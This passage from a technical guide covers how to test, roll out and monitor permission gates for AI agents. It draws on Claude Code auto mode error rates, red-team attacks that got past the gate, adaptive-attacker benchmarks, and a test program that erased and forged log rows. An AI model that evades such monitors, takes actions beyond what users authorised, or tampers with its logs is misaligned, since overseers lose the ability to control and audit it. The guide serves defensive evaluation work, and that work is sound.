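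Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for auto mode, which uses a language model to decide whether a coding agent's action fits the user's request. The complete system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. If 10 out of 10,000 actions were harmful and the system missed 17% of them, it would make about 8.3 correct denials and 40 false ones, so about 17% of its denials would be correct.

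Auto mode's fast filter, on its own, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the real unauthorised actions. Adding a slower second check on the calls it flagged reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is, as with a trust threshold.

### What a perfect score proves

If a gate fails with probability p on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

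(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%. A gate that has wrongly denied none of 300 legitimate actions could therefore still deny about 100 of 9,990 every day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. With Jing's eight harmless programs, the false denial rate could be as high as 31%.

Repeated runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three models, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on each model's attack success rate would be 0.4%. If every attempt at a scenario had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent trials,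 and the limit would be 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues avoid overstating their evidence by treating all runs of a scenario as one group when they calculate confidence intervals.

The auto mode test also had few attacks to prevent, because an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off. The test therefore mostly measured how well those models resist these particular attacks, and it shows very little about what auto mode adds.

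### What synthetic tests leave out

A fixed attack script doesn't change when the gate refuses. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced scripts with a simulated customer who changes tactics in response to the assistant's replies. Across six models, this raised the failure rate by 17.53% compared with four earlier kinds of attack. Completing an unrelated, legitimate task before the attack raised it by a further 17.01%. The attacker in these tests is the user, so the results don't measure lineage gates, but someone who can send several emails to an accounts assistant could adapt in a similar way.

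A gate can also do well on known attacks only because it was tuned to them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode, then tested the improved version on a set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. A builder should likewise keep some pairs hidden from whoever adjusts the gate.

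The people who write a gate's rules often write its tests too, so a danger they overlook can be missing from both. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their best guard's rules didn't cover, and all five got past it. An outside tester who hasn't read the rules is more likely to think of such cases.

Short synthetic tasks also rarely contain lineages built up over months of consolidation. To include them, the tester can take old payments from the company's records, remove private details, and use their real lineages in new pairs.

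Human review is another weak point, and some tests, like MAP-Graph's, don't measure it because they count a hold as a success. In the Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so finance staff might do better with real payments. Still, a builder should test the reviewers and the approval screen together with the gate.

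### Introducing the gate in stages

A new gate should start in shadow mode, in which it logs its decisions but doesn't enforce them. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends recording actions first, then comparing the gate's decisions with existing practice, then enforcing clear rules for well-understood actions, and only then widening enforcement.

Shadow mode finds problems that isolated tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text. On its first day in shadow mode, it mistook repeated star ratings for fabrication, an error that would have recurred daily. After a fix, it raised no alarms for 26 days. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which tests software upgrades for agents, shadow mode found 40% of the detected problems and isolated tests found the rest.

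26 quiet days would be too short for the accounts assistant because, with monthly consolidation and a three-step window, the legitimate payment in the earlier example fails only after the second rewrite. The shadow period should cover several payment cycles, or the team should replay old payments with their full lineage.

Shadow mode also can't show the consequences of a denial, because every payment still goes through. An allowlist entry that each payment renews therefore never expires, and the lockout described earlier can't occur. Fraudulent payments also go through, so the company must keep its existing approval process during this stage.

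Enforcement should begin with actions flagged as irreversible, because mistakes there do the most damage. These actions are also less common, so the team can examine every denial and hold. The team can then extend enforcement to other actions one type at a time, starting with those on which the gate and experienced staff rarely disagreed.

Later changes to the rules need the same care. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) requires a new policy to meet set limits on security, usefulness, reliability and speed before it enters shadow mode. After shadow mode, the policy applies to a limited share of traffic, and the previous version stays in force or returns if results get worse.

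### What to record for each decision

The team can investigate an error only if the log preserves the information the gate had at the time. A complete record of the email payment would contain the following.

| Part of the record | Email payment |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | The tool, all arguments, the agent, the user and the session |
| Supporting items | IDs, sources and trust levels of the note and the email |
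| Extent of the search | Two steps, ending at an original source |
| Result of each check | The blocklist entry that matched, and every score with its limit |
| Versions | The rules, lists, gate software and model in use |
| Decision | Deny, "blocked source", with the time |
| Human answer | None; for a hold, who answered, when, and what the screen showed |
| Outcome | Did not run; the supplier later said that the account wasn't theirs |

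The combined policy stops at the first check that leads to a denial, but it helps to run the remaining checks too and log their results. The log then shows whether another gate would have caught the fraud if the blocklist entry had been missing.

The log needs separate entries for proposed and executed actions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, later actions overwrote the effects of two successful attacks, so the final state looked normal and the attacks were visible only in the list of executed actions.

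The record must show the policy version the gate was using, which may differ from the latest saved version. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that reports both, so administrators can see when a change takes effect. The gateway also saves each policy change and its log entry in a single step, so neither can be saved without the other.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. Jing kept a log in a folder that the test programs could change. With the gate switched off, one program erased 47 rows and another added a false row.

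### What to watch, and when to change a setting

The log shows denials, but actions the gate wrongly allowed look like ordinary successful ones. The team has to search for these errors by comparing payments with suppliers' statements, checking a random sample of allowed actions, and sending harmless test actions that the gate should deny. It should also check a random sample of denials, because users may not report every mistaken one.

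| What to watch | When to act | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions allowed | After a single confirmed case | Block the source, search past actions for it, and add a new test pair |
| False denials by lineage length | When they rise beyond a certain length | The window or the way sources carry forward |
| "Missing lineage" denials | When they jump after a software update | The software that records lineage |
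| Share of legitimate actions at each trust score | When it no longer supports the limit calculated from costs | The trust threshold |
| Time that actions spend on hold | When requests expire before anyone answers | The number of reviewers, or which actions carry the flag |
| Test requests that reviewers wrongly approve | When the share rises | The number of requests and the approval screen |
| Repeated denials of the same action | After about three in a row | Stop the agent and ask a person |

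Claude Code similarly stops the agent after three consecutive denials or 20 in a session. In ordinary use, after a single denial, it instructs the agent to look for a safer way to do the task.

Daily counts of false denials vary by chance, so a small rise shouldn't prompt a change to the gate. If a gate averages 200 false denials a day and they occur independently, the count will fall between about 172 and 228 on 95% of days. In practice, false denials tend to come in groups, for example when one faulty record affects many payments, so the normal range is usually wider. The team can get a baseline from its own data by running the gate in shadow mode.

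The team should replay the saved decisions and the test pairs before it applies any new threshold or list entry. If a lower threshold would release 50 legitimate payments but also one known fraud, it would reduce the total number of denials but make the gate less safe. After a confirmed break-in, however, a new blocklist entry should take effect immediately, and the team should run the replay afterwards to find any legitimate payments that the entry stops.
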